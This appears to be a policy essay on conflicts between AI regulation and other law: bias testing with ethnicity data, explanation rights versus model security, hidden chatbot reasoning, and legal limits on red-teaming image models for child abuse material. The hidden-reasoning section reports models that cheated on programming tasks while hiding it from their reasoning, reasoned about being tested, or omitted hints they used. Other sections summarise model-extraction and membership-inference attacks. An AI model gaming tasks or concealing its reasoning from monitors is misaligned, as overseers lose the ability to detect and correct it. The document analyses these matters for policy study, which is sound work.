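The condition on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) can be circular. To make synthetic records that reproduce the link between ethnicity and rejection, someone first needs real records that contain both. Van Bekkum therefore expects that companies may need the exception to create the synthetic data.

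Keeping other parties from seeing the data protects applicants, but it complicates testing when one company builds a tool and another uses it. The employer knows the applicants and the final decisions, while the vendor knows the model and can fix it. Under Article 10(5), only the vendor could use ethnicity data. The employer can now run its own test, but it cannot pass the individual records to the vendor. It could send totals, such as 30 acceptances out of 100, if the groups are large enough to keep applicants anonymous. The vendor would then learn of any gap between groups but might not be able to trace its cause.

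The deletion rule makes later checks harder. A tool that passes a test in January may behave differently by June, after an update or a change in who applies. If the company has deleted the ethnicity data by then, it has to collect it again from new applicants, and an outside investigator cannot repeat the January test. The compliance checklist by Punzi and colleagues partly addresses this by covering whether companies log every access to the sensitive data and every deletion. Such a log can show that the company handled the data properly, but not that it calculated the gap correctly. Keeping anonymous totals would help investigators check the calculation.

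### Lenders in the United States

American lenders have worked under similar restrictions for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, religion and other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, so that loan officers cannot misuse the information. For mortgages on a person's main home, however, lenders must request much of this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. A bank that makes both mortgages and car loans therefore has much better data for detecting discrimination in its mortgages than in its car loans.

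This is not a strict conflict either, because Regulation B has an exception for "self-tests". A lender may ask about race to check its own compliance. If it then corrects any likely violation, opponents generally cannot obtain the results in court. But the protection is narrow and does not cover a statistical analysis of the lender's existing loan files.

The federal government has since moved to weaken one of the main reasons for testing. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed to state that the 1974 Act does not support disparate-impact claims. The proposal would keep the ban on intentional discrimination and the general ban on asking for sensitive data,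 but a lender with no duty to avoid unequal effects has less reason to measure them.

According to another order, from December 2025, Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs. If a state really required a false output and federal law forbade it, a company would face a strict conflict.

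That description does not fit the Colorado law as the state passed it in 2024. The law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, but it did not require equal acceptance rates or any particular output. A presidential order also cannot override a state statute by itself; that takes a federal statute or a valid rule made under one.

The claim is somewhat persuasive in a narrower case. Suppose a hiring score is meant to predict job performance. If people in the smaller group who score 50 perform as well as people in the larger group who score 60, the score underrates the smaller group, and raising that group's scores makes them more accurate. But if people with the same score perform equally well in both groups, raising only one group's scores makes them less accurate. The company needs to know who belongs to which group to tell these cases apart, so a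 ban on collecting that data also makes it harder to find out whether a correction would improve accuracy.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Companies that cannot ask people about their ethnicity sometimes infer it. American lenders and regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. Suppose 20 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority, so the odds that she belongs to it are 1 to 4. If members of the minority are six times as likely as other people to live in her neighbourhood, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent. The method assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where she lives.

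Errors in these guesses can hide a real gap. Suppose the company in the hiring example correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group. It labels 190 people as members of the smaller group, but 100 of them belong to the larger one. On average, the tool accepts 67 of those 190, or 35 per cent, and 363 of the other 910, or 40 per cent. The measured gap shrinks from ten points to less than five, and a gap that large would occur by chance alone nearly one time in four.

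If the company knows its error rates, it can work backwards to the true figures, but only when the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. Often the two are related. For example, a person from a minority who lives in a mostly white, wealthy area is harder to identify, and her address may also help her application.

Real error rates can be much higher than 10 per cent. In 2014 the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, published a study that checked BISG against mortgage records in which borrowers had stated their race. When the researchers counted someone as African American only if BISG gave a probability of at least 80 per cent, they correctly identified fewer than a quarter of African American borrowers. The trade group had an interest in discrediting the method, which regulators were using against car lenders. A lower threshold would have identified more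 African American borrowers but also produced more false matches.

Mistakes in inferring people's ethnicity can also exaggerate a disparity. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues examined mortgage data and found that this could happen when people were assigned to groups using a probability cut-off. People whose ethnicity can be inferred with the most confidence tend to live in segregated neighbourhoods, where lenders may reject more applications for other reasons. A company that relies on inferred ethnicity should therefore report how it assigned people to groups, and ideally check a sample against self-reported ethnicity.

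In Europe, Article 9 still applies when a company infers sensitive data instead of collecting it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can count as special category data. A company that estimates ethnicity from names still needs Article 4a or another exception. It may also hold wrong guesses about people who never agreed to be classified.

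### Letting someone else hold the data

In *"What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand"* (2021), Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related roles. Some had no access to any personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and use it to check for discrimination. Many lacked the data they felt they needed. They also struggled with how to define groups, how to obtain meaningful consent and whether a private company should infer someone's ethnicity at all. The study predates the AI Act and does not count how many systems went untested because of privacy law.

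*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), on the more recent Dutch student case, states that privacy law often makes group labels unavailable, and that the uncertain relationship between the AI Act and the GDPR increases the need for methods that work without those labels. The auditors used software that sorts similar people into clusters and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. This can give an early warning, but a cluster of, say, young vocational students who live near their parents is not an ethnic group, and people still have to work out whether the difference amounts to discrimination.

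Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, already held data that the software lacked on where students and their parents were born. It gave the auditors totals for groups of students, not individual records. The totals showed that the agency had selected students with a non-European migration background for checks more often than students of Dutch origin. The agency did not have to ask students about their origins or keep a new file on them.

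Airbnb, the accommodation platform, used a different kind of third party in the United States. An outside partner looked at guests' first names and profile photos and recorded the race that a host would probably perceive. In 2022 Airbnb reported that, in the previous year, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 per cent of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1 per cent for guests perceived as white. Perceived race was a sensible measure because hosts see guests' names and photos. It would be less suitable for testing a credit model that does not use photos.

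Article 4a leaves some doubt about such arrangements, because it bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data. Van Bekkum thinks the same words in Article 10(5) rule out a data-sharing platform but may let a provider receive anonymised data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a statistics office. It is less clear whether an outside auditor working for the company counts as another party. If so, the condition would discourage independent testing, which is often more credible than a company's own. The Commission and the EDPB are planning joint guidelines that could settle this, and IAPP reports that they will cover bias detection.

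### Has the new law changed practice?

There is little sign so far that companies are testing more for bias under Article 4a, which took effect only four months ago. No company has published a bias test that it says the new permission made possible. Compliance advice is also not yet fully up to date. The November 2026 checklist by Punzi and colleagues still follows the numbering of the deleted Article 10(5).

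Employers and other deployers also have little reason to use Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no obligation to detect bias. An employer that finds a ten-point gap has created evidence that rejected applicants could use against it, and Article 4a has no equivalent of the American protection for self-tests. Collecting ethnicity data also costs money and risks a leak. Companies that preferred not to look for bias can no longer blame the GDPR as easily, but they still have these other reasons.

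The prospects are better for providers of high-risk systems, because they will have to examine their data. Many are probably waiting for the guidelines, the technical standards and the December 2027 deadline. If they start testing for ethnic bias then, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the permission and how much to the duty. Companies like Breeze, which have the permission but no duty under the AI Act to test, would provide clearer evidence of the permission's effect.

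## Explaining decisions versus protecting the system

A bias test compares groups, but someone denied a job or loan by an AI system usually wants to know the reason for that particular decision. EU and US law both entitle some people to an explanation. But a detailed explanation can help competitors copy the system, help fraudsters evade it, or reveal information about the people whose data trained it. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet went to court in Austria to avoid giving such an explanation.

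### The duties on each side

| Rule | What it requires | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the part that a high-risk system played in a decision, and the decision's main elements | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Make a high-risk system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output | From December 2027 for listed uses |
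| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Give refused borrowers specific reasons | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Keep personal data secure, in proportion to the risk | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Protect a high-risk system against attacks | From December 2027 for listed uses |

The two EU rights to an explanation cover different decisions. The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person bases on a high-risk system's output. An applicant can use the GDPR if the recruitment tool rejects her automatically, or Article 86 if a recruiter decides after reading the tool's ranking. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* limits the newer right to cases where no other EU law gives the same right, and makes it subject to exceptions in EU or national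 law. Under either right, the employer needs a record of what the tool did, which the tool's logs can help provide.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, which agrees with Mahale's reading. But a company could argue that no hiring tool counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply in December 2027, so the date is not quite certain.

American lenders have a narrower and more practical duty. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones, according to a federal notice on Justia (2024), a legal information site. The CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from this duty. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statute and the regulation still apply. The lender's notice can be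 short. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, in activeMind.legal's copy, lists "confidentiality attacks" among the threats that providers must address "where appropriate", a qualification that leaves room for explanations. Trade secret law, by contrast, gives a company a right to protect its secrets but does not oblige it to keep them. A company loses that protection if it fails to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which encourages it to say little, but it may publish its own scoring formula whenever it likes. A bank that licenses a formula from a vendor may have a contractual duty to keep it confidential, but the contract does not excuse the bank from complying with the GDPR.

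### How an explanation gives away a model

Suppose a lender uses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = 400 + 3 × income in thousands of euros − 60 × missed payments + 8 × years at current address

An applicant with an income of €30,000, two missed payments and five years at her address scores 410, below the pass mark of 450. If the lender tells her that her score changes by 3 points per €1,000 of income, −60 per missed payment and 8 per year at her address, she has all the formula's weights and can work out its constant, 400, from her own score. A rival who saw only scores would need four, from suitably different applications, because the formula contains four unknown numbers. With 500 inputs, the rival would need about 500 scores, but one full explanation would still be enough.

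In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that explanations also make it easier to copy more complicated models. They studied explanations based on the gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, the gradient is *w*, the list of weights.

They also proved that an attacker who sees gradients can recover the weights of a common type of network with one hidden layer of *h* units, provided that the units' weights are independent of one another. Each unit switches on for some inputs and off for others. Between these switches the network is linear, so its gradient stays constant. The attacker moves along a straight line through the possible inputs and finds each switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Subtracting the gradients on either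 side gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign, which further queries determine. The number of queries grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, however many inputs the network has. If the attacker sees only predictions, it grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs times *h*.

In their experiments, Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers on the originals' predictions, with and without gradients.

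| Model to copy | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network for handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network for handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network for small colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, the saving fell to about tenfold. Blurring the gradients by averaging them over slightly altered images made practically no difference to the attack. However, an attacker who guessed the wrong type of network sometimes gained little. Milli and colleagues attacked their own models through a hypothetical explanation service, so the experiments show how the copying works but not that anyone has stolen a commercial model this way.

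### How an explanation exposes training data

An explanation can also reveal whose records a company used for training. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied membership inference, in which an attacker has someone's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model on its HIV patients, an attacker who confirms that a person's record was used learns that the person has HIV.

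The attack works because training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it has seen. Small changes to one of those examples then barely affect the output, so the numbers in its gradient explanation are small and similar. The attacker calculates the variance of these numbers for a record and, if it is low, guesses that the record was in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues tested this on six datasets. Half of the records came from the training data, so a random guess was right half the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records with 600 inputs and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. It failed on two sets of images. It also failed on census and diabetes records, which had far fewer inputs and whose models performed about as well on new records as on training records. An ordinary credit scorecard is more like the census data, so it is probably easy to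 copy but unlikely to reveal who was in its training data.

SmoothGrad and LIME, two explanation methods that average over many altered inputs, leaked nothing measurable in these tests. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is partly because the altered inputs are unrealistic, which can also make the explanations less accurate. A company that chooses such a method for its privacy may therefore give customers a less accurate explanation of the decision.

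Explanations that show the most influential training records are much riskier. The researchers trained a simple model on the diabetes data and generated an explanation of its decision about each training record, showing the five most influential records. In 63 per cent of cases, the explanation included the record itself. This happened for every child under ten, a group that made up 0.2 per cent of the data. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so small groups are often more exposed, although Black people in the census data were less exposed than average.

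### Newer attacks and defences

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Several concern counterfactual explanations, which give a small change that would have led to a different decision, such as one fewer missed payment. These help both applicants and attackers because they show where the boundary between acceptance and refusal lies. In one study, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original model in about 93 per cent of cases on census data. More recently, Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from the best possible counterfactuals, often with far fewer queries than an older method needed. Limiting the number of queries therefore protects a system less than it used to.

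Another attack targets the person who receives the explanation. The attacker submits their own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then obtains another customer's explanation report and infers that customer's data from it. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attack works even if the customer's record was never in the training data, so the company has to protect the report itself, as Article 32 of the GDPR already requires for personal data.

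Other results are weaker. In a test on home-loan data, an attack using counterfactuals identified about 5 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of records outside the training set, but in several tests on other data it did little better than guessing. Oksuz and colleagues point out that many studies improved the explanation and the attack method at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the explanation contributed. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

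*DeepLeak* (2026), which covers 15 explanation methods, reports the most encouraging defence. Trimming, masking and adding noise to the explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. But noise that protects training data may not prevent model copying. In a separate study, altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Refusing to explain is not a complete defence either, because an attacker can sometimes build substitutes from the predictions alone.

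The duty to explain a decision and the duty to secure the system usually involve a trade-off, because each extra detail in the explanation may help an attacker slightly.

### What the EU Court requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, arose after a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in October 2019.

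CK still did not get her explanation. Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the judgment, so she went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. She had good reason to check it, because the score the company had given her showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being turned down.

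The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company cannot avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. If the Austrian court confirmed that the score Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the actual assessment, the company also had to explain why.

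The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a linear scorecard, a full answer of this kind amounts to a list of weights. But the lender in the earlier example could tell its applicant that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of two. Even if she knew her score and the pass mark, she would learn only that a missed payment lowers her score by at least 40 points, not the actual figure of 60. This answer is more useful to her than the formula and reveals less to a rival. Whether one such example is enough depends on the case, because it would not tell her which other data the lender had used.

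A company that believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the rights on both sides. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, and should look for a way to inform the person without harming anyone else's rights. The outcome should not be a refusal to tell the person anything. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a country to fix the result in advance, as Austria had done with a statute that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret.

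The judgment gives no formula for this weighing. Presumably an authority would ask whether CK needs a particular detail to contest the decision, how much disclosing it would damage the company, and whether a less revealing answer would serve her as well. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and the EU's trade secrets directive lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings in trade secret cases. According to its preamble, the directive should not affect people's rights over their data.

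The trade secret claim did not create a strict conflict, because Dun & Bradstreet had a right to protect its formula and that right could give way.

### When a bank may not explain

Money-laundering law comes closer to a strict conflict. Banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities, and they may not warn the customer. Springlex's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) gives the text of the ban in a new EU regulation that applies from July 2027. A bank and its staff must not disclose that they have assessed a transaction as part of this reporting duty, or that they have sent or will send information about it to the authorities. Until the regulation applies, national laws under an older directive contain a similar ban.

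Suppose a bank's software freezes a customer's account without human involvement because her transfers resemble a known laundering pattern, and the bank reports her. She asks the bank why it froze her account. A truthful explanation of the logic would reveal the suspicion and break the ban, while silence or a false explanation would break Article 15(1)(h). Unlike the lender, the bank cannot solve this by giving less detail, because even a general reason would warn her. If no other rules applied, this would be a strict conflict.

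The legislature resolved this conflict with an exception. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict the right to an explanation where necessary and proportionate, for example to investigate crime. Such a law must set out the scope of the restriction and safeguards against abuse. It can also keep the customer from learning about the restriction if telling her would defeat its purpose. Article 76 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) will apply this exception directly to AI. Banks may use AI in their customer checks if a person meaningfully reviews important decisions, such as closing an account, and if customers can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. These customer rights do not extend to reports of suspicion.

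The exception refers to reports, but the ban also covers assessments, including those that end without a report. If a bank examined a transfer and found nothing wrong, and the customer then asked about it, the bank would probably stay silent, though its right to do so is less clear.

Withholding an explanation can also alert customers that they have been reported. If a bank blocks 1,000 payments in a month and explains all except the ten it has reported, those ten customers can guess why. To avoid this, the bank has to give the same vague answer to many customers it does not suspect. Some of their payments were blocked because of software errors that they could have quickly resolved, for instance by showing that a large transfer was the deposit on a house. The exception protects investigations, but someone else, such as the bank's supervisor, then has to look for the errors that customers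 can no longer point out.

### Hidden reasoning in chatbots

The most capable chatbots write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their makers often show users only a summary. OpenAI did this when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic showed Claude's full reasoning in February 2025 but switched to summaries for long passages that May, and Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed users its R1 model's raw reasoning.

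OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the reasoning text: user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor its models. The second reason is well founded. In *s1*, a paper from early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues collected reasoning text for only 1,000 questions from a Google model that still displayed it. Training an open model on this text roughly doubled its score on a mathematics competition. Showing only a summary does not fully prevent such copying, because a rival can ask the model to write out its reasoning again in the answer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests asked Claude to write out its reasoning in this way.

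The argument about monitoring is less obvious. OpenAI wants to check a model's reasoning for signs of deception, which works only if the company does not train the model to make that text presentable. In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If the public could read the raw text, the company would come under pressure to remove offensive or embarrassing passages, and training the model to leave them out could also lead it to hide deception. That is a good reason to be careful about training, but a company could publish the text and still resist the pressure.

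Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for outside researchers to evaluate the model. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, examined o1 in 2024, it could not see the hidden reasoning and had to rely mainly on the model's actions. A year later, OpenAI gave Apollo the raw reasoning of a newer model, o3. The researchers found two kinds of passages that a summary might have left out. Some were about whether the model was being tested, and others were worded so oddly that the researchers could not tell what they meant.

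Even the raw text of a model's reasoning does not fully explain its answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint hidden in a question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

No law in the EU or the United States requires a company to publish a model's raw reasoning or show it to every user, so hiding it from users is a company's choice. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for the Commission's AI Office, and allows the Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it. California's SB 53 lets large developers remove trade secrets from the safety frameworks they must publish. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes furthest by committing signatories to give some independent evaluators access to a model's reasoning where it is available.

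The GDPR could still require an explanation in an individual case. If an employer let a chatbot reject applicants without human review, the employer would have to explain the procedure actually applied, and it might have only the provider's summary to work from. The chatbot's raw reasoning would probably not be enough by itself, since the Court of Justice rejected detailed accounts of every step. An applicant might also request any stored reasoning about her as her personal data, and an authority or a court would then consider the provider's trade secret claim.

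### Does layered disclosure work?

In all three areas, lawmakers and companies have adopted some form of layered disclosure. The public learns little, the person affected learns enough to challenge a decision, and an auditor, authority or court can see much more. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of 57 studies, likewise recommends basing access to explanations on a person's role.

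Lenders and employers can preserve most of both explanation and security by giving applicants less detail than auditors. Applicants rarely need a model's exact weights, and auditors can examine the weights without publishing them. A lender could give each applicant the main reasons for the decision and one realistic change that would have altered it, limit repeated queries, and store the explanations as securely as the applications. Many applicants, or one attacker with many accounts, could still combine their answers to copy the model. If a scorecard has only a handful of inputs, the lender probably has to accept that a determined rival will copy it. The loss would be mainly commercial, unless fraudsters could use the copy to work out which false details would get them a loan.

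The greater risk is that nobody checks whether the simple explanation is true. CK's own score contradicted the decision against her, and she could not have discovered why from the information the company gave her. Layered disclosure works only if the authority has staff who can test a model and if it acts quickly. CK's case concerned a contract that cost €10 a month, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after Dun & Bradstreet lost its first case.

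The arrangement is weaker for hidden reasoning, because the company largely chooses the evaluators and decides what they may see. OpenAI's cooperation with Apollo shows that outsiders can study raw reasoning without publishing all of it. But uninvited researchers cannot repeat the work, and a company can end access after an unwelcome result. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must give vetted researchers access to data. A similar right of access to reasoning text would let researchers check the companies' findings without giving the text to rivals.

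## Testing image models versus the law on child abuse material

Governments expect developers to stop their image models from producing sexual images of children, and the AI Act has required it since 2 December 2026. The usual way to check a safeguard is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to defeat it. But making even one such image is a crime in most countries, so anyone who tests a model this way may need permission from the state.

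*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who can legally handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and how, mainly under American law. The police can hold it, train detection software on it and generate it. Hotlines such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) can hold it and train software on it, but they cannot legally generate it, so they cannot test an image model directly. AI developers generally cannot legally do any of these things, although they can obtain digital fingerprints of known images. Only the police can therefore legally run a direct test, and they may lack the money or the expertise.

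### The law in the UK, the US and the EU

| | Is making a realistic AI image of this kind a crime? | Is there an exception for AI testers? | Must developers prevent such images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Not yet, but ministers can create one | Many online services must reduce the risk of illegal content |
| US (federal law) | Generally yes | No | No general duty, but they must report what they find |
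| EU | Generally yes, under national law | Only where national law provides one | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |

British law treats a realistic computer-made image the same as a photograph. Someone who merely possesses one can plead a legitimate reason, but that defence does not cover making it. A person who made an image can avoid conviction by proving that this was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that testing its model prevents crime, but its engineers would be making that argument as defendants in a criminal trial. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), an article from a Christian charity, developers "cannot carry out safety testing" under these laws. That slightly overstates the law, but it is probably close to what a company's lawyers would advise.

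The government proposed an exemption in November 2025. Hanson (2025), the minister responsible, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that it would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The final version is in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create illegal material, or whether someone has built or adapted it for that purpose. The regulations can set conditions and fees for authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

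Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until the government makes the regulations, which it does not appear to have done yet. A British company that ran a direct test today would be in the same legal position as in 2025. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government said it left the details to regulations because the offences are serious and the rules need to be adapted quickly.

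In the United States, one federal statute bans obscene images of minors, including computer-generated ones. Another bans images altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct, whether or not they are obscene. Neither has an exception for testers. The first covers attempts, so a tester could in principle commit a crime even if the model refused the request. It provides a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, but not for people who produce them. A tester might argue that the images have scientific value and are therefore not obscene, but few companies would want to be the first to make that argument in court.

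A recent appeal decision narrowed the law on possession but gives testers little protection. In *United States v. Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) ruled for the Seventh Circuit that the Constitution protected a man accused of keeping obscene AI-generated images at home. The government had conceded that the images depicted no real child. The court relied on older Supreme Court decisions about privacy in the home and about computer-made images, though it expressed some concern about where those decisions draw the line. The man still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. A company's test produces images outside the home, so the ruling does not protect it. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law for the age of generative AI.

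In the EU, the AI Act now prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that generate CSAM. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament explained in its press release *AI Act* that providers may still sell a general image model if it has adequate technical safeguards against creating this material, and that the ban also applies to deployers who use a system to create it.

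Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the prohibition has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive that requires member states to criminalise conduct involving CSAM "when committed without right". The directive's preamble mentions medical and scientific purposes as possible grounds for a defence. A member state could therefore authorise testing, much as the UK plans to, without changing the AI Act.

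The AI Act is not the main obstacle to testing, because it excludes most tests done before a product reaches the market. National criminal law has no such exclusion. Germany, for example, punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026). The paper examines whether an AI provider can also be criminally liable for images its users make. If it can, a German developer has a strong reason to find out what its model will produce, but the ban on generating CSAM is an equally strong reason not to run the test.

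### How the law deters American testers

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has done the most detailed work on the legal risk to American testers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a summary of a study she co-wrote, states that legal risk is hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. In Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Pfefferkorn says that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to stop do not.

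Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has nothing to gain from testing less. Its account is therefore more persuasive than that of a company that dislikes testing and could use the law as an excuse. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it could, but holds back because it is unclear which parts of the work are legally risky. Much of the deterrent therefore comes from legal uncertainty as well as the ban itself.

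Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute, a "safe harbour", that would let AI companies test their models without fear of prosecution. She also suggests that the Department of Justice could publish a promise not to prosecute such tests, much as it did in 2022 for security researchers who look for software flaws in good faith. But the promise would not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption cannot protect anyone from federal charges. Companies could also negotiate individually with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

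AI companies cannot solve the problem on their own. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on them to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models responsibly, but it recognised that this would not remove criminal liability.

Congress has considered bills on related subjects. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced one on removing CSAM from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. According to Congress Docket, the Senate passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) in May 2026. The act limits liability for companies that store CSAM for the police, but not for those that test models. In July 2026, Kale and colleagues were still calling on policymakers to let approved institutions evaluate models under secure conditions.

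### What developers do instead

In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, signed up to Thorn's voluntary Safety by Design principles, which include red-teaming for child sexual abuse material. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details. Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing with harmless stand-ins or avoiding such tests altogether.

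Most developers also try to keep illegal material out of the training data. They can exclude websites known to host it, compare images with the fingerprints of known CSAM, and use classifiers to flag images that look abusive. Fingerprint matching can show that a dataset no longer contains exact or near copies of listed images, but it cannot find images that are not on the list. If a dataset contained 10,000 illegal images and the filters caught 99.9 per cent of them, 10 would remain. Researchers do not know whether so few would matter.

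Even perfect filtering of illegal images might not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment that used eyeglasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. Her team removed about 94 per cent of the images of children from the training data, but the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people with glasses, and the models produced blond people wearing glasses, although no training image had shown both.

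Thorn therefore suggests assuming that a model can produce sexual images of children if it can depict both children and naked adults. A developer can usually test for those two abilities lawfully, and the result is a useful warning before release. But it does not show how often the model would combine them, or whether the finished product's filters would block the resulting images. The eyeglasses experiment has a similar limit, since a model may combine some subjects more easily than others. Removing all adult nudity from the training data is safer, but it also removes lawful uses such as medical illustration and art.

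Classifiers can also check what a model produces. Developers cannot collect CSAM to build them, so they depend on organisations with authorised access. Thorn, which builds such classifiers, does not review the material directly, so when one performs poorly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners that are allowed to store and view CSAM. A partner can measure how much of its collection a classifier recognises and how many harmless images it flags by mistake. Those figures do not show how often a particular image model produces illegal material, and the classifier may perform worse on new kinds of image. If the developer publishes the model for download, users can switch the classifier off.

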